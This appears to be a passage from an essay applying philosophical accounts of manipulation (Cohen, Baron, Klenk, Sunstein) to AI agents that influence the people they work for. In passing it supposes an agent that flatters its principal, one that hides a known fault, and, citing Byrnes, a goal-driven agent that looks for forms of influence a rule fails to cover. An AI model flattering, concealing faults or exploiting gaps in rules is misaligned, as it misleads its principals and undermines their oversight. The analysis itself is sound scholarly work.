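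Shlomo Cohen (2025), in a book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, denies that any set of conditions defines manipulation or that it has a clear boundary. In his view, influence is more or less manipulative depending on features such as whether it exploits psychological weaknesses, how hidden it is, and how far it departs from what people would expect in the situation. This view supports a graded approach but not a limit on the amount of influence, because a large effect on someone's decision is not one of the features. A plain warning of a serious fault could completely change the decision and still hardly be manipulative.

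Marcia Baron comes closer to the idea of a budget by treating manipulativeness as a vice of excess, whose opposite is failing to offer helpful counsel. A host who lets a drunken guest drive home has influenced the guest too little. An agent that stayed silent about the fault would have the same failing, which suggests a minimum level of influence as well as a maximum. Baron's standard also covers how, when and why one tries to influence people, so it can't be expressed as a single amount. Influence can also be excessive without being manipulative, as when someone keeps offering sound arguments after being asked to stop.

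Michael Klenk argues that people manipulate when they influence others without caring whether their method reveals good reasons. This account also covers agents that have no incentive to influence their principals. The path-specific agent that flattered its principal only because flattery was quicker to write would be manipulative on this account, even though it gained nothing from the instruction that followed. Removing the incentive to steer would not be enough to prevent manipulation, because the agent would also have to care whether its messages gave the principal good reasons.

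Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy think that practical work can go ahead without a full definition of manipulation. Cass Sunstein proposes a legal right against certain kinds of manipulation and argues that an approximate definition is enough for that purpose. Similarly, a designer could forbid an agent from hiding known faults without settling what manipulation is. Byrnes worries that a capable agent with its own goals would then look for every form of influence that the approximate definition leaves out.
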